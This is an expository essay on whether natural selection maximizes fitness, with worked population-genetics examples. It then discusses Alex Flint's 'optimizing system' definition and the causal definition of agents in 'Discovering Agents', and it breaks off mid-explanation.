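Mean fitness reliably rises in some sexual populations. Birch lists the conditions of the standard result: the trait depends on one gene, mating is random, each genotype has a constant fitness, and selection works only through survival. The sickle-cell example meets these conditions, and mean fitness rises until the sickle allele reaches a frequency of one ninth, which maximizes mean fitness under random mating. For the continuous-time model of one gene, Harper's *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory* (2009) describes half the mean fitness as a potential, meaning that the population always moves along its slope. The potential then rises at a rate equal to the variance of the alleles' fitnesses.

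In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran constructed a two-gene model in which every genotype's fitness is constant, yet mean fitness decreases and the population settles far from any fitness peak. According to Birch, Moran thought this discredited the whole picture of selection as hill-climbing.

The trouble comes from recombination, because a gene can raise a parent's fitness in one combination and lower its offspring's in another. This happens in a single generation in a model simpler than Moran's, where each organism carries one copy of each of two genes. The combination AB has fitness 1.2, ab has 1, and the mismatched Ab and aB have 0.5 each. A population that is half AB and half ab has a mean fitness of 1.1. Selection raises the share of AB to 54.5%, which by itself would bring the mean to 1.11. But when the survivors mate at random and the two genes assort independently, about a quarter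 of the offspring are mismatched, so the next generation's mean fitness falls to 0.96.

In this model the mean eventually recovers because AB takes over. In Moran's stronger result, the population also comes to rest somewhere other than a peak.

### A prisoner's dilemma

Mean fitness can also fall without recombination, and keep falling to its lowest possible value, when an individual's fitness depends on what others do. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A defector gets 5 against a cooperator and 1 against another defector. A cooperator gets 3 against another cooperator and 0 against a defector.

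Suppose that cooperators and defectors are asexual types that meet at random, and that an individual's average payoff is its number of offspring. If 10% of the population are defectors, then

- cooperators average $0.9\times 3 + 0.1\times 0 = 2.7$,
- defectors average $0.9\times 5 + 0.1\times 1 = 4.6$,
- the population's mean is $0.9\times 2.7 + 0.1\times 4.6 = 2.89$.

By the replicator equation, the defectors' share in the next generation is $0.1\times 4.6/2.89$, or 15.9%. If $y$ is their share, mean fitness is $3-y-y^2$, which falls as $y$ rises. Defectors have higher fitness than cooperators at every value of $y$, so they keep spreading until mean fitness reaches 1.

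| Generation | Defectors | Mean fitness | $-\ln$ of defectors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2.89 | 2.30 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.82 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 24.7% | 2.69 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 52.0% | 2.21 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 84.0% | 1.45 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 99.3% | 1.02 | 0.01 |

The Price equation splits the change in mean fitness in the first step into two terms. The variance in fitness is 0.325, and dividing it by the mean of 2.89 gives a selection term of +0.112, which is how much the mean would have risen if both types had kept their old payoffs. But both types now meet more defectors, so the cooperators' payoff falls from 2.7 to 2.52 and the defectors' from 4.6 to 4.36. These losses make the transmission term −0.187, and the total change is −0.075.

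Fisher's theorem holds in this example, because his partial change is the +0.112. Biologists disagree about whether to call that number the effect of natural selection. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* does so, and concludes that selection can only improve fitness, while a deteriorating environment may cancel the improvement. The Oxford biologist Alan Grafen, a leading defender of this view, argues in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* that Fisher explained a simple and robust intuition badly. Grafen's *A simple completion of Fisher’s fundamental theorem of natural selection* (2020) also derives a formula for the total change, with terms for the deteriorating environment, population density, mutation and selection for intermediate trait values.

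The mathematician Warren Ewens accepts the theorem but rejects the causal reading. On his account, the partial change is the part that can be calculated without knowing who mates with whom. Mating determines how alleles combine into genotypes, which alters their average effects in the next generation, but the partial change uses only the current generation's average effects. Birch agrees with Ewens, because selection itself often changes the average effects by changing allele frequencies. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) also calls it obvious that the theorem doesn't capture everything selection does to mean fitness.

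The prisoner's dilemma supports the sceptics because selection is the only process in it. Defectors have more offspring and so become more common, which lowers payoffs. Even if the loss of 0.187 is due to the environment, selection still produced that environment.

The philosopher Samir Okasha has suggested a narrower claim, that the partial change is the change selection would cause in a constant environment. Birch replies that the claim is empty in cases like this one, because the mix of types is part of the environment and selection can't act without changing the mix.

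### The distance that keeps falling

The last column of the table also moves in one direction, and this is an example of a general result. It concerns a population's distance from an *evolutionarily stable state*, a mix of types that selection restores after a small disturbance. Write $x_i$ for the share of type $i$ and $f_i(x)$ for its fitness when the population is $x$. A state $\hat x$ is evolutionarily stable if, for every other population $x$ close to it,

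$$\sum_i \hat x_i f_i(x) > \sum_i x_i f_i(x).$$

The right-hand side is the population's mean fitness. The left-hand side is the mean fitness that individuals in the proportions $\hat x$ would have if they lived in that population. In the prisoner's dilemma, the stable state is all defectors. A defector's fitness exceeds the population mean by $(1-y)(2-y)$, which is positive whenever any cooperators are left.

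The information distance from the current population to the stable state is

$$D(\hat x\,\|\,x) = \sum_i \hat x_i \ln\frac{\hat x_i}{x_i}.$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, now in natural logarithms and comparing the population with the state it is heading toward instead of with a baseline. It is zero only at the stable state, but it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping $x$ and $\hat x$ changes its value. If the stable state contains only defectors, the sum reduces to minus the logarithm of the defectors' share. In the first generation, it falls from 2.30 to 1.84.

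Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, gives the result for continuous time, along with its earlier history. When the stable state contains every type, $D$ is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that changes in only one direction as a system runs and so shows where it settles. The proof takes one line, because under the continuous replicator equation

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = -\Big(\sum_i \hat x_i f_i(x) - \sum_i x_i f_i(x)\Big),$$

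and the bracket is positive exactly when the stability condition holds. Baez and Pollard (2015), in *Relative Entropy in Biological Systems*, derive the same formula without requiring the stable state to contain every type, so it covers a state of all defectors. The population must start with at least some of every type that the stable state contains. Without any defectors, the distance is infinite and nothing changes.

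With separate generations, as in the table, the guarantee is weaker. The distance changes by

$$-\sum_i \hat x_i \ln\frac{f_i(x)}{\bar f(x)}$$

per generation, where $\bar f$ is mean fitness. If the stable state is a single type, the sum has only one term, and the distance falls whenever that type is fitter than average. Here it falls by $\ln(4.6/2.89)$, or 0.46. If the stable state is a mixture, its members can be fitter than average overall while the average of the logarithms is still negative, and then the distance grows. Harper claims that the result holds for separate generations in this case too, but the proof uses an inequality in the wrong direction. Bhattacharjee, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Periodic orbits in deterministic discrete-time evolutionary game dynamics*, get the inequality right for a similar model. They find that a falling distance implies evolutionary stability,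 but not the reverse.

Rock-paper-scissors gives a counterexample to Harper's claim. When a win is worth 2, a tie 1 and a loss 0.1, the even mixture is evolutionarily stable. Yet if a population starts at 40% rock, 30% scissors and 30% paper, its information distance from that mixture grows from 0.0095 to 0.0120 in the next generation, because the step is too large and the population overshoots. The example also contradicts a more general theorem in *Stability of Evolutionary Dynamics on Time Scales* (Harper and Fryer, 2012) when each time step is a full generation.

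In the prisoner's dilemma, evolution supplies an ordering of populations by their information distance from universal defection, with closer populations ranked higher. This is the reverse of ranking them by mean fitness. If the baseline treats all shares of defectors as equally likely, then by generation 8 the population scores 7.1 bits of optimization power on this ordering and 0.01 bits on the mean-fitness ordering.

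We can write down this ordering before seeing the outcome, because the stable state follows from the payoffs. But the ordering is specific to one game. Some games have two stable states, and the starting population determines which of the two distances falls. Other games have no stable state, and populations may cycle.

Harper also notes that the replicator equation has the same form as Bayes' theorem. A type's share corresponds to a hypothesis's prior probability, its fitness to the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, and its new share to the updated probability. Baez and Pollard accordingly interpret the distance as the information a population has "left to learn", which in this population is that defectors have higher fitness.

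### Individuals as maximizers

When everyone defects, mean fitness is as low as it can be, yet no individual would gain by switching, because a lone cooperator would get 0 instead of 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is a best reply to what the others do. Perhaps selection makes individuals maximize their own fitness, even if it doesn't maximize the population's mean.

Biologists who study animal behavior often work out which strategy would give an animal the most offspring and assume that animals will use it. *Fitness Maximization* (Birch, 2017) separates this kind of assumption about individuals from claims about the population's mean fitness. It also separates claims about where a population stops changing from claims about the direction in which it changes. Together these distinctions give four possible principles, and Birch argues that none of them implies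 any other.

Since the late 1990s, Grafen has tried to justify the assumption mathematically in what he calls the formal Darwinism project. He relates the Price equation to an optimization program of the kind economists use, with a set of available phenotypes and a quantity to maximize. In the basic version, the quantity is an individual's expected relative fitness.

Two ideas connect the sides. There is *scope for selection* if the population's average for some heritable score would be expected to change. The score can be any number that offspring inherit as the average of their parents' contributions, whether or not actual genes produce it. There is *potential for positive selection* if selection would favor some available phenotype if it were present. Grafen proved four links in 2002, which types A and B can illustrate if they are the only phenotypes available:

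- If every individual has the best phenotype, there is neither scope nor potential. A population of A's is in this position.
- If all individuals fall short of the best by the same amount, there is potential but no scope, as in a population of B's.
- If individuals differ in expected fitness, there is scope, and each gene's share changes by its covariance with relative fitness. With equal shares of A and B, this is the familiar gain of 2.4 points.
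- If there is neither scope nor potential, every individual has the best phenotype. This follows from the other three links.

The proofs assume that there is no mutation, that parents pass on their genes fairly, and that all individuals face the same problem with the same options. The 2002 version also excludes social behavior and any dependence of fitness on how common a type is. In 2006 Grafen extended the links to social behavior by replacing individual fitness with inclusive fitness, which also counts an individual's effects on the reproduction of its relatives. He still required fitness to be independent of how common each type is, so the theorem doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma. The biologists Andy Gardner and John Welch have proposed treating the current mix of types as part of everyone's shared environment. Birch observes that under this approach a strategy can be optimal in one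 generation and not in the next.

Birch's main objection is that having neither scope nor potential for selection is not the same as being at a stable equilibrium. The population in which the sickle allele has a share of one ninth is stable, but it has scope because its members differ in fitness, and potential because resistance to malaria goes together with higher fitness. Conversely, a population in which everyone carries exactly one sickle allele has neither scope nor potential, because everyone has the best phenotype. But after one round of random mating, a quarter of the offspring have two sickle alleles and a quarter have none. With the fitnesses used earlier, mean fitness drops from 1 to 0.775.

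Okasha and his fellow philosopher Cédric Paternotte point out a related weakness in the definition of scope. Because the score can be hypothetical, any difference in fitness guarantees scope for selection, even if no actual gene is correlated with fitness and no gene's share is about to change.

Laurent Lehmann and François Rousset, in *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization* (2014), object to Grafen's treatment of social behavior, which covers only cases where the effects of different individuals' behavior on fitness add up. In other cases, they argue, individuals can still be described as maximizing something, but it generally isn't fitness. The payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma don't add up, since defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector.

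Grafen himself drew attention to the sickle-cell cases, and concedes that they may "call into question the meaning and value of the links". Birch reports that Grafen still thinks biologists should generally expect "something close to fitness maximization", with exceptions in particular circumstances. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world*, a later paper in the project, includes a Price equation and a version of Fisher's theorem but no explicit maximization result. It explains that a main purpose of the earlier results was to show that the project's measure of fitness deserved the name, and expresses hope for a more direct argument that doesn't depend on particular genetic systems.

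Birch thinks that what can be shown in general is too weak to support the biologists' assumption, and recommends looking for conditions under which maximization does occur and checking whether particular traits met them. The biologist Peter Hammerstein's "streetcar" theory is an example. A population makes temporary stops that depend on genetic details, such as the sickle-cell equilibrium, but a new mutation can move it on, as a gene that gave resistance to malaria without anaemia would. Hammerstein argues that the final stop is a Nash equilibrium. Reaching it requires suitable mutations and an environment that stays the same for long enough, and biologists have to check by observation whether a given trait had both. This argument doesn't apply to Grafen's theorems, because they assume there is no mutation.

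### A one-way quantity without a goal

A quantity can move steadily in one direction even though nothing is pursuing that change. For example, suppose molecules switch between two shapes, each with a 10% chance of switching every second. If 90% start in one shape, 82% will be in that shape a second later, and the mixture will approach 50% of each. Its information distance from the even mixture falls from 0.51 to 0.26 in the first second and keeps falling. Baez and Pollard prove that this distance keeps falling in all systems that switch among a finite set of states at fixed rates, and identify the result with a version of the second law of thermodynamics.

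*Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem* notes that, even under conditions where selection raises mean fitness, populations don't usually follow the path of steepest increase. The paper also calls comparing selection to goal-directed choice misleading.

Something that pursues an outcome will change course when its usual route stops leading there. Suppose an experimenter reduces the defectors' payoffs from 5 and 1 to 2 and 0, and raises a cooperator's payoff against a defector from 0 to 1. Cooperators are now fitter at every share, so the defectors decline. The population moves away from the state it had been approaching, and the old information distance rises. No part of the process compensates for the change, because the next generation depends only on the current shares and payoffs. Whether selection can still qualify as an optimizing system, or be usefully described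 as an agent, depends on definitions that require something other than a rising quantity.

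## Optimizing systems defined by attractors

Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, defined the term "optimizing system" in a 2020 LessWrong post, *The ground of optimization*. An optimizing system tends to evolve towards a small set of states, the *target set*, from any state in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, and it still tends towards the same target set when perturbed. A system can move steadily in one direction without meeting this definition.

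In symbols, let $\phi_t(s)$ be the state that the system reaches at time $t$ if it starts in state $s$. A target set $T$ and a basin $B$ must satisfy

$$T \subset B, \qquad |T| \ll |B|, \qquad \phi_t(s) \to T \ \text{ for every } s \in B.$$

Mathematicians call a target set of this kind an attractor. Flint states the definition in words and doesn't say how to measure the size of a set, and several objections start from that omission. According to a review posted under the essay, the clause about perturbations is redundant, because a disturbance that leaves the system inside its basin can't stop it from reaching the target. Perturbing a system is therefore a way to find out how large its basin is.

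### A ball, a robot and a tree

Flint's simplest example is a ball in a valley. The basin is everywhere in the valley the ball could be placed, and the target is the bottom. Moving the ball uphill or changing its speed only delays its arrival, but turning it into a cube would stop it from getting there.

Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If someone builds a barrier halfway down, a ball on its own stops there, but the robot can lift it over. The ball and robot together withstand more kinds of perturbation than the ball alone, so Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree and proposes three ways to compare systems:

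- *Robustness* is the number of dimensions along which one can perturb the system without changing where it is heading, together with the size of the perturbations it can absorb.
- *Duality* is the extent to which the system divides into a part that does the optimizing and a part that it optimizes. The robot and the ball divide neatly. A tree keeps growing towards its full size after losing branches or even its trunk, but no part of it does the optimizing separately from the rest.
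- *Retargetability* is the possibility of giving the system a different target by a microscopic change. Flipping a sign in the robot's code could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. No microscopic change does this to a ball on its own, and changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require altering the DNA in all its cells.

Improving one of these properties can weaken another. The robot makes the system robust to barriers, but a cut wire or a single wrong bit of code can now ruin it.

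Basins are easy to overestimate, as another of Flint's examples shows. A short program finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly subtracting $0.004\,x(x^2-2)$ from an estimate $x$. If someone overwrites the estimate mid-run, the program can bring it back to $\sqrt 2$. The basin is smaller than the one Flint gives, which includes every number the computer can represent. An estimate of −1 leads to $-\sqrt 2$, 0 never changes, and 30 leads to larger and larger numbers.

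### The bottle cap and the liver

Improbable outcomes score high on optimization power. The AI researcher Daniel Filan raised two cases in which the wrong things seem to get credit as a result.

Hardly anyone would call a bottle cap an optimizer, but a cap that keeps half a litre of water in a bottle can score about $3\times10^{26}$ bits. This score assumes that the bottle is in a room 100,000 times its size, and that the baseline treats every position in the room as equally likely for each molecule. Each molecule inside the bottle then contributes 16.6 bits.

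Flint answers that the water ends up in the bottle only if it started there, so the basin and the target are the same set. If someone moves a molecule outside the bottle, nothing brings it back.

A reader of the post objected that Flint got this result by choosing a basin equal to the target. She suggested including positions outside the bottle in the basin, then checking whether molecules that start there end up inside. An ordinary cap still fails, because molecules outside stay outside. A cap that let molecules in but not out would pass, since molecules bouncing around a sealed room would eventually all get trapped. This test is better because the choice of basin doesn't determine the result in advance. Flint accepts that a container built to collect water poured anywhere into it passes in a similar way. He compares it to the ball in the valley and says that nothing about it resembles agency.

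Filan's other case is a person who earns money. Without a liver the person would die and earn nothing, so a measure based on improbable outcomes might count the liver as an optimizer of income. Flint replies that the optimizing system is the person together with the economy. He argues that asking whether the liver does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

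Filan commented that his question does have an answer, which is that a liver optimizes several things in the body but not income. Flint's definition can't give that answer because it applies only to whole systems. This limitation is mostly an advantage when applying the definition to natural selection, since a population has no separate part that does the selecting.

### Evolution in Flint's essay

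Flint works through about ten cases, but natural selection isn't one of them. He calls life on Earth an optimizing system in passing, when he describes an existential catastrophe as the moment that system leaves its basin. He also considers whether selection drives the growth of a single tree and decides that it doesn't, though it may have produced the seed.

The reader who discussed the bottle cap proposed a way to fill the gap. Her state space is every arrangement of matter on a planet, her basin is the arrangements that contain living things, and her target is those in which the kinds and numbers of living things stay roughly stable. A predator that eats all its prey dies out too, and the remaining species settle into a balance. Many different balances are possible, and on her account intelligence just happened to be part of the one life reached, so it is a mistake to say that natural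 selection optimized for it.

This proposal is hard to test because it doesn't specify how stable the numbers must be or for how long. The answers are clearer in small models of populations.

### One fitness peak with recurring mutation

Types A and B again have fitnesses of 1.1 and 1, in a population of a million. In each generation, one in a thousand offspring of either type now mutates into the other. The state of the population is the share of type A, so the state space runs from 0 to 100%.

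Selection and mutation balance when type A's share is 98.9%. Let the target be every share within half a percentage point of that, a range that covers 1% of the state space. The basin is the entire state space. Even if an experimenter removes every A, mutation produces new ones, and after 104 generations the population is back in the target. Without mutation, a population that had lost all its A's would never regain them.

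This population is an optimizing system by Flint's definition, but it is robust only to changes in type A's share. If the climate changes and type A's fitness falls to 0.9, type A declines and nothing compensates, so the population is like the ball without the robot. It also scores low on duality and retargetability, since redirecting it takes a change of climate, which is not microscopic.

Both scores rise if the system includes the plant breeder who sows more seed from type A because of its flowers. The breeder is then a distinct part that does the selecting, and a small change in the breeder's brain could make type B the favorite.

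### Several peaks

The two-gene model of the previous section has two peaks, AB with a fitness of 1.2 and ab with a fitness of 1. The mismatched combinations, Ab and aB, are less fit than either. The system's state is the share of the population that has each of the four combinations. A few ABs can't spread through a population of abs, because they mate mostly with abs and half the offspring of those matings are mismatched. Both all-AB and all-ab are therefore stable.

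In a population that starts as a mixture of AB and ab, AB takes over if its initial share is above a threshold between 28% and 29%, and ab takes over if AB's share is below it.

Flint allows a target set with several members, such as the multiple low points of a valley. If the target consists of both peaks, all-AB and all-ab, nearly every population is in the basin. If the target is all-AB alone, the population still qualifies as an optimizing system, but with a smaller basin. An all-AB population recovers if an experimenter replaces 60% of it with ab's, but replacing 80% pushes it out of the basin, and it ends up all ab, with a mean fitness of 1 instead of 1.2.

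Under this definition, all-ab is as valid a target as all-AB, so calling the population an optimizing system does not imply that it reaches the best available state.

### A rock-paper-scissors cycle

In a population of three types that play rock-paper-scissors, the state is each type's share of the population. Suppose individuals reproduce continuously, and a win raises an individual's growth rate by as much as a loss lowers it. Under the replicator equation, the product of the three shares stays constant, and the population circles the even mixture without converging to it.

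A population that starts at 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors follows a loop in which each share varies between 27% and 40%. If a disturbance shifts it to 60%, 20% and 20%, each share varies between 13% and 60% from then on. Nothing brings the population back to its old loop, so that loop has no basin around it and the population fails the test. Flint rejects a satellite as an optimizing system for the same reason, since a push puts it into a new orbit and it has no tendency to return.

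Later in the essay, however, Flint gives a satellite's orbit as an example of a *limit cycle*, a loop that a system settles into, which conflicts with the earlier example. A true limit cycle attracts nearby states, so it would satisfy the definition, with the whole loop as the target set. The population here fails the definition because it doesn't return to its loop, not because it keeps changing.

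With the payoffs used earlier (2 for a win, 1 for a tie and 0.1 for a loss), whether the population counts as an optimizing system also depends on the timing of reproduction. If reproduction is continuous, the population spirals in to the even mixture and counts as an optimizing system with that mixture as its target. With separate generations, it overshoots, and small departures from the mixture grow by about 12% per generation.

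### Adaptation without a known ceiling

Real populations keep producing new types, unlike the populations considered so far, which have a fixed list. The best evidence on how long adaptation can continue comes from an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski started in 1988 with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, all from the same ancestral strain. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to a fresh flask with a limited supply of glucose, where the bacteria go through between six and seven generations.

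Because the researchers keep frozen samples, they can let evolved bacteria compete against the ancestor. Fitness in this experiment is the ratio of their growth rates in that competition, so it can rise over time.

Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, compared two curves for the growth of mean fitness over 50,000 generations $t$:

$$w = 1+\frac{at}{t+b} \qquad\text{and}\qquad w=(1+bt)^a .$$

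The hyperbola on the left levels off at $1+a$. The power law on the right grows ever more slowly but has no upper limit, and it fitted the data better. When both were fitted to the early generations alone, the power law predicted later fitness well, while the hyperbola underestimated it. With $a$ at about 0.095 and $b$ at about 0.005, the power law gives a fitness of 1.7 at generation 50,000. It would reach 2 after about 300,000 generations and 4.7 after 2.5 billion.

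Lenski, Wiser, Ribeck and colleagues (2015) then tested the prediction over another 10,000 generations, in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories in the long-term evolution experiment with Escherichia coli*. After more than 1,100 new contests, the power law was still the better fit. Couce, Limdi, Magnan and colleagues (2024), in *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, measured how disrupting each gene with an insertion affects fitness. Beneficial mutations of this kind became much scarcer as the populations adapted, while the proportion of harmful ones changed little. This is consistent with fitness rising more and more slowly, though the rise need not end. The power law's good fit doesn't prove that fitness can increase without limit, and there must be a limit, since no cell can divide infinitely fast.

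For Flint's test, the state space can be all possible mixtures of genotypes in a flask, and the basin those that contain bacteria able to grow there. The target is harder to choose, because nothing in the experiment favors one fitness threshold over another. One could choose all populations with a fitness of at least 1.5, which the fitted curve passes at about generation 14,000. Such populations are presumably a tiny part of the state space, so this target satisfies the definition, but a threshold of 1.6 or 1.7 would satisfy it equally well.

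Flint himself accepts a case like this. For the person who earns money, the target is a high bank balance, which he notes has no upper bound. When a commenter asked about someone who wants to travel as fast as possible, Flint conceded that a target set can't represent a direction without a destination.

Several readers suggested replacing the target set with a utility function that the system tends to increase. Flint worried that some utility function fits any behavior. A reader answered with the example of a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. If someone moves the rock out of the box, nothing else happens, so only a constant utility function fits, and that shouldn't count. Flint then leaned towards thinking that the change could work if it came with a measure of how tightly the utility function constrains the system. He still wanted the definition to pick out systems that "get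 back on track" after a push.

That requirement separates open-ended adaptation from motion. A spacecraft coasting through empty space also gets farther from its starting point, but if something reverses its course, it keeps going the wrong way. Bacteria can recover from harmful mutations. In *Pervasive compensatory adaptation in Escherichia coli*, Moore, Rozen and Lenski (2000) let 14 genotypes with one or two harmful mutations evolve for 200 generations. Most gained more fitness than undamaged controls did, while keeping the original mutations and compensating for them through other genetic changes.

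A trend without an endpoint therefore satisfies Flint's definition only if someone picks an arbitrary threshold. If the definition used a rising quantity instead of a target set, adaptation in a constant environment would qualify without a threshold. This change doesn't cover every evolving population, because mean fitness can fall when an individual's fitness depends on what others do.

### Heat in a metal bar

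If one end of a metal bar is hot, the heat spreads until the whole bar has the same temperature. A commenter pointed out that this seems to satisfy the definition of an optimizing system. The target is a uniform temperature, and the basin is every temperature distribution that doesn't vaporize the bar. If so, any closed physical system is an optimizing system, since they all tend towards disorder.

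Flint had already considered this for the universe as a whole. Nearly all its possible states are close to maximum disorder, so the target takes up almost the entire basin. The universe is therefore at most an extremely weak optimizing system. The commenter replied that this depends on how one counts the states.

A group of 100 of the previous section's two-shape molecules ends up with roughly half in each shape. If the state is the number of molecules in one of the shapes, there are 101 states, and a target of 40 to 60 contains only 21 of them. If the state specifies each molecule's shape, there are $2^{100}$ states, and the same target contains 96% of them. The molecules therefore pass the test under the first definition of the state but not the second.

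The commenter preferred the coarse count because people usually care about things like temperature rather than individual molecules. For populations, the detailed count seems more useful. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to assign types to a million individuals make 98.9% of them A's, so selection with recurring mutation still passes. If the two types had equal fitness, mutation alone would bring the population to about half A's and half B's, and the population would fail as the molecules do.

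The detailed count doesn't exclude drift, though. In a population of 100 with no mutation and no differences in fitness, chance eventually eliminates one of the two types, after about 139 generations on average if they start out equally common. The target is all-A or all-B, which is two states out of $2^{100}$. If someone reintroduces the lost type, chance again eliminates one or the other. This population is an optimizing system by Flint's definition, so the definition doesn't distinguish selection from drift.

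Another commenter argued that, strictly speaking, no closed physical system qualifies as an optimizing system. A growing tree gives off heat, and if one counts all the ways that heat can be arranged, the number of possible states rises rather than falls. Flint suggests either assuming an outside source of power or applying the definition only up to some time $T$. *Defining optimization*, an undated wiki page from the research group Dovetail, also concludes that optimization can be temporary. Both approaches work for the bacteria, which get fresh glucose every day and lose their heat to the surroundings.

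### Padding the state space

Adding irrelevant variables can also make a basin look larger. Suppose an experimenter puts ten switches next to a flask of bacteria, each with a spring that returns it to "off". The state space is now 1,024 times as large, because each switch could be on or off. The target, in which all the switches are off, is the same size as before. The system therefore appears to have gained 10 bits of optimization, even though nothing has happened to the bacteria.

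The commenter who raised this problem suggested choosing the simplest adequate state space. He doubted this would fully solve the problem, since observers can disagree about what is simplest. He hoped their measurements would at least agree to within a constant, as different versions of Kolmogorov complexity do, but thought even this might be impossible.

A remark in a later discussion of Flint's definition suggests another repair. If two distant planets are about to collide, the universe as a whole is an optimizing system with the collision as its target, even though nothing humans do on Earth contributes to it. Splitting the state space into parts that don't affect each other, and judging each part separately, would avoid this problem.

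This removes the switches, because they have no effect on the bacteria, but it doesn't help when the extra possibilities belong to the organisms themselves. Allowing four versions of each gene instead of two enlarges the state space just as much as adding switches would, and there is no separate part to remove.

### Targets that look natural

One commenter thought that whether a system counts as optimizing depends mostly on the choice of target. People count a system as optimizing when its end states seem to them to form a natural group, and what seems natural depends on what they have seen before. They then build things around that idea, which makes it seem more natural to the next observer.

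The extreme case is a target chosen to match whatever happened. *Defining optimization* doesn't consider this a serious challenge, but expects a good definition to deal with it. Perturbation partly does. If the population that drifted to the genotype 0110100011 restarts from a different point, it will almost certainly drift to a different genotype. Flint's definition can therefore rule out that target by experiment, without penalizing the target for the length of its description.

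However, experiments can't settle which of several real attractors is the target. Flint denies that moving billiard balls form an optimizing system, because nudging one ball changes where they all come to rest. But if the target is the set of all states in which no ball is moving, the table reaches it from any start and after any nudge, and those states are a tiny fraction of all the combinations of position and speed.

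The satellite is similar. The reader who discussed the bottle cap noted that air resistance gradually slows the satellite, so in the long run it is an optimizing system whose target is wreckage on the ground. Adding rockets that hold it in orbit makes the original orbit its target, and air resistance is then a perturbation rather than part of the system.

Flint's negative examples are therefore negative only for particular targets and boundaries. Likewise, the claim that evolution is an optimizing system is incomplete without a specified population, target and set of perturbations.

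### Optimization in a single step

Flint's definition compares earlier states with later ones, but some optimization methods don't improve an answer gradually. For example, a program can minimize $x^2-6x$ by setting the derivative, $2x-6$, equal to zero and solving for $x=3$. The commenter who raised this case added that the usual definition of an optimization problem doesn't mention time, so it would be surprising if optimization had to involve it.

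If someone changes the 6 to an 8 while the program is running, it outputs 4, and no later step corrects it. A program that moves downhill in small steps would recover from having its current estimate overwritten. So it is not enough to reply that the computer still passes through a series of physical states and ends with 3 in the right place from many different initial contents of its memory.

Another commenter proposed treating direct solution as a separate kind of optimization, one that relies entirely on a model of the problem instead of repeated trials. That seems the better response, because it allows for optimizers that Flint's definition doesn't cover. This limitation doesn't affect cumulative selection, which proceeds by many small steps. A single round of filtering is more like the one-step program. If a disease kills every B in one season and then disappears, nothing removes B's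 introduced afterwards.

### Optimization without agency

Flint agrees that a black hole pulling in the matter of a galaxy is an optimizing system, and says that his definition isn't yet a good account of agency. *Defining optimization* also counts simple attractors as optimizers, but calls them "boring" and treats agents as the more interesting class.

The review of Flint's essay proposes that learning distinguishes agents from other optimizing systems. An agent can steer towards an outcome in many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. The reviewer argues that without this requirement, the risks from optimization would include bacteria that spread an infection and runaway global warming, which call for very different remedies. By this standard, we can't infer anything about agency from type A's return to 98.9% after a disturbance, because its fitness advantage was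 the same throughout. To test for agency, we would have to change the rules under which A and B compete and see whether anything adapts.

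## Agents defined by causal adaptation

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of agency on this kind of test, in which someone changes the rules and watches for a response. It defines an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. The paper, written mostly by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, was published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023.

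Under the causal definition, a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm, by contrast, would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A definition that considers only what a system actually does, such as one based on how compactly a goal describes the system's behavior, may mistake the rock for an agent.

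### A mouse on ice

The formal tool is a *structural causal model*, a set of variables with one equation for each. Each equation gives its variable's value in terms of random noise and the variables that directly affect it, called its parents. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation, for example with a fixed value, and leaving the others unchanged.

In the paper's main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares in a row and goes left or right ($D$). The floor is icy, so the mouse's new position ($X$) matches its choice with probability $p = 0.75$, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left otherwise. The utility $U$ is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if not. A mouse that chooses to go right gets it with probability

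$$0.75\times 0.9 + 0.25\times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

and one that chooses to go left gets it with probability 0.30. If $q$ falls to 0.1, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left. The same happens if $q$ stays at 0.9 but the ice gets so slippery that $p$ falls to 0.25. If both change, going right is best again.

An ordinary causal model can't represent this change in the mouse's behavior, because the equation for $D$ is fixed. Kenton and colleagues therefore pair every variable with a *mechanism variable*, which determines how the original variable depends on its parents. They write mechanism variables with a tilde and call the original variables *object-level*. Here $\tilde D$ is the mouse's decision rule, $\tilde X$ is the slipperiness $p$, and $\tilde U$ is the cheese probability $q$. Most work on causal models assumes that mechanisms don't affect one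 another. The law relating altitude to air temperature, for instance, is the same in every country. Agents are the exception, because an agent's decision rule depends on how the rest of the world works.

A *mechanism intervention* is a lasting change to one of these rules. Suppose the mouse starts every round on the middle square and can learn only from earlier rounds. Moving the cheese for a single round is an object-level intervention, which the mouse cannot adapt to, while moving it for every round is a mechanism intervention. To measure the mouse's decision rule, an experimenter has to wait until its learning has settled and then watch many rounds (strictly, infinitely many).

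### How the algorithm labels decisions and utilities

The algorithm first tests which variables affect which. For each ordered pair, it holds all other variables fixed, changes the first variable, and checks whether the distribution of the second changes. If it does under any of the settings tried, the algorithm draws an arrow from the first to the second. For the mouse, this produces arrows from the cheese probability and the slipperiness to the decision rule.

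The mouse's position matters only as a means of getting cheese. To identify the goal, the algorithm uses lasting changes that make a variable $V$ independent of its object-level parents $\mathrm{Pa}^V$:

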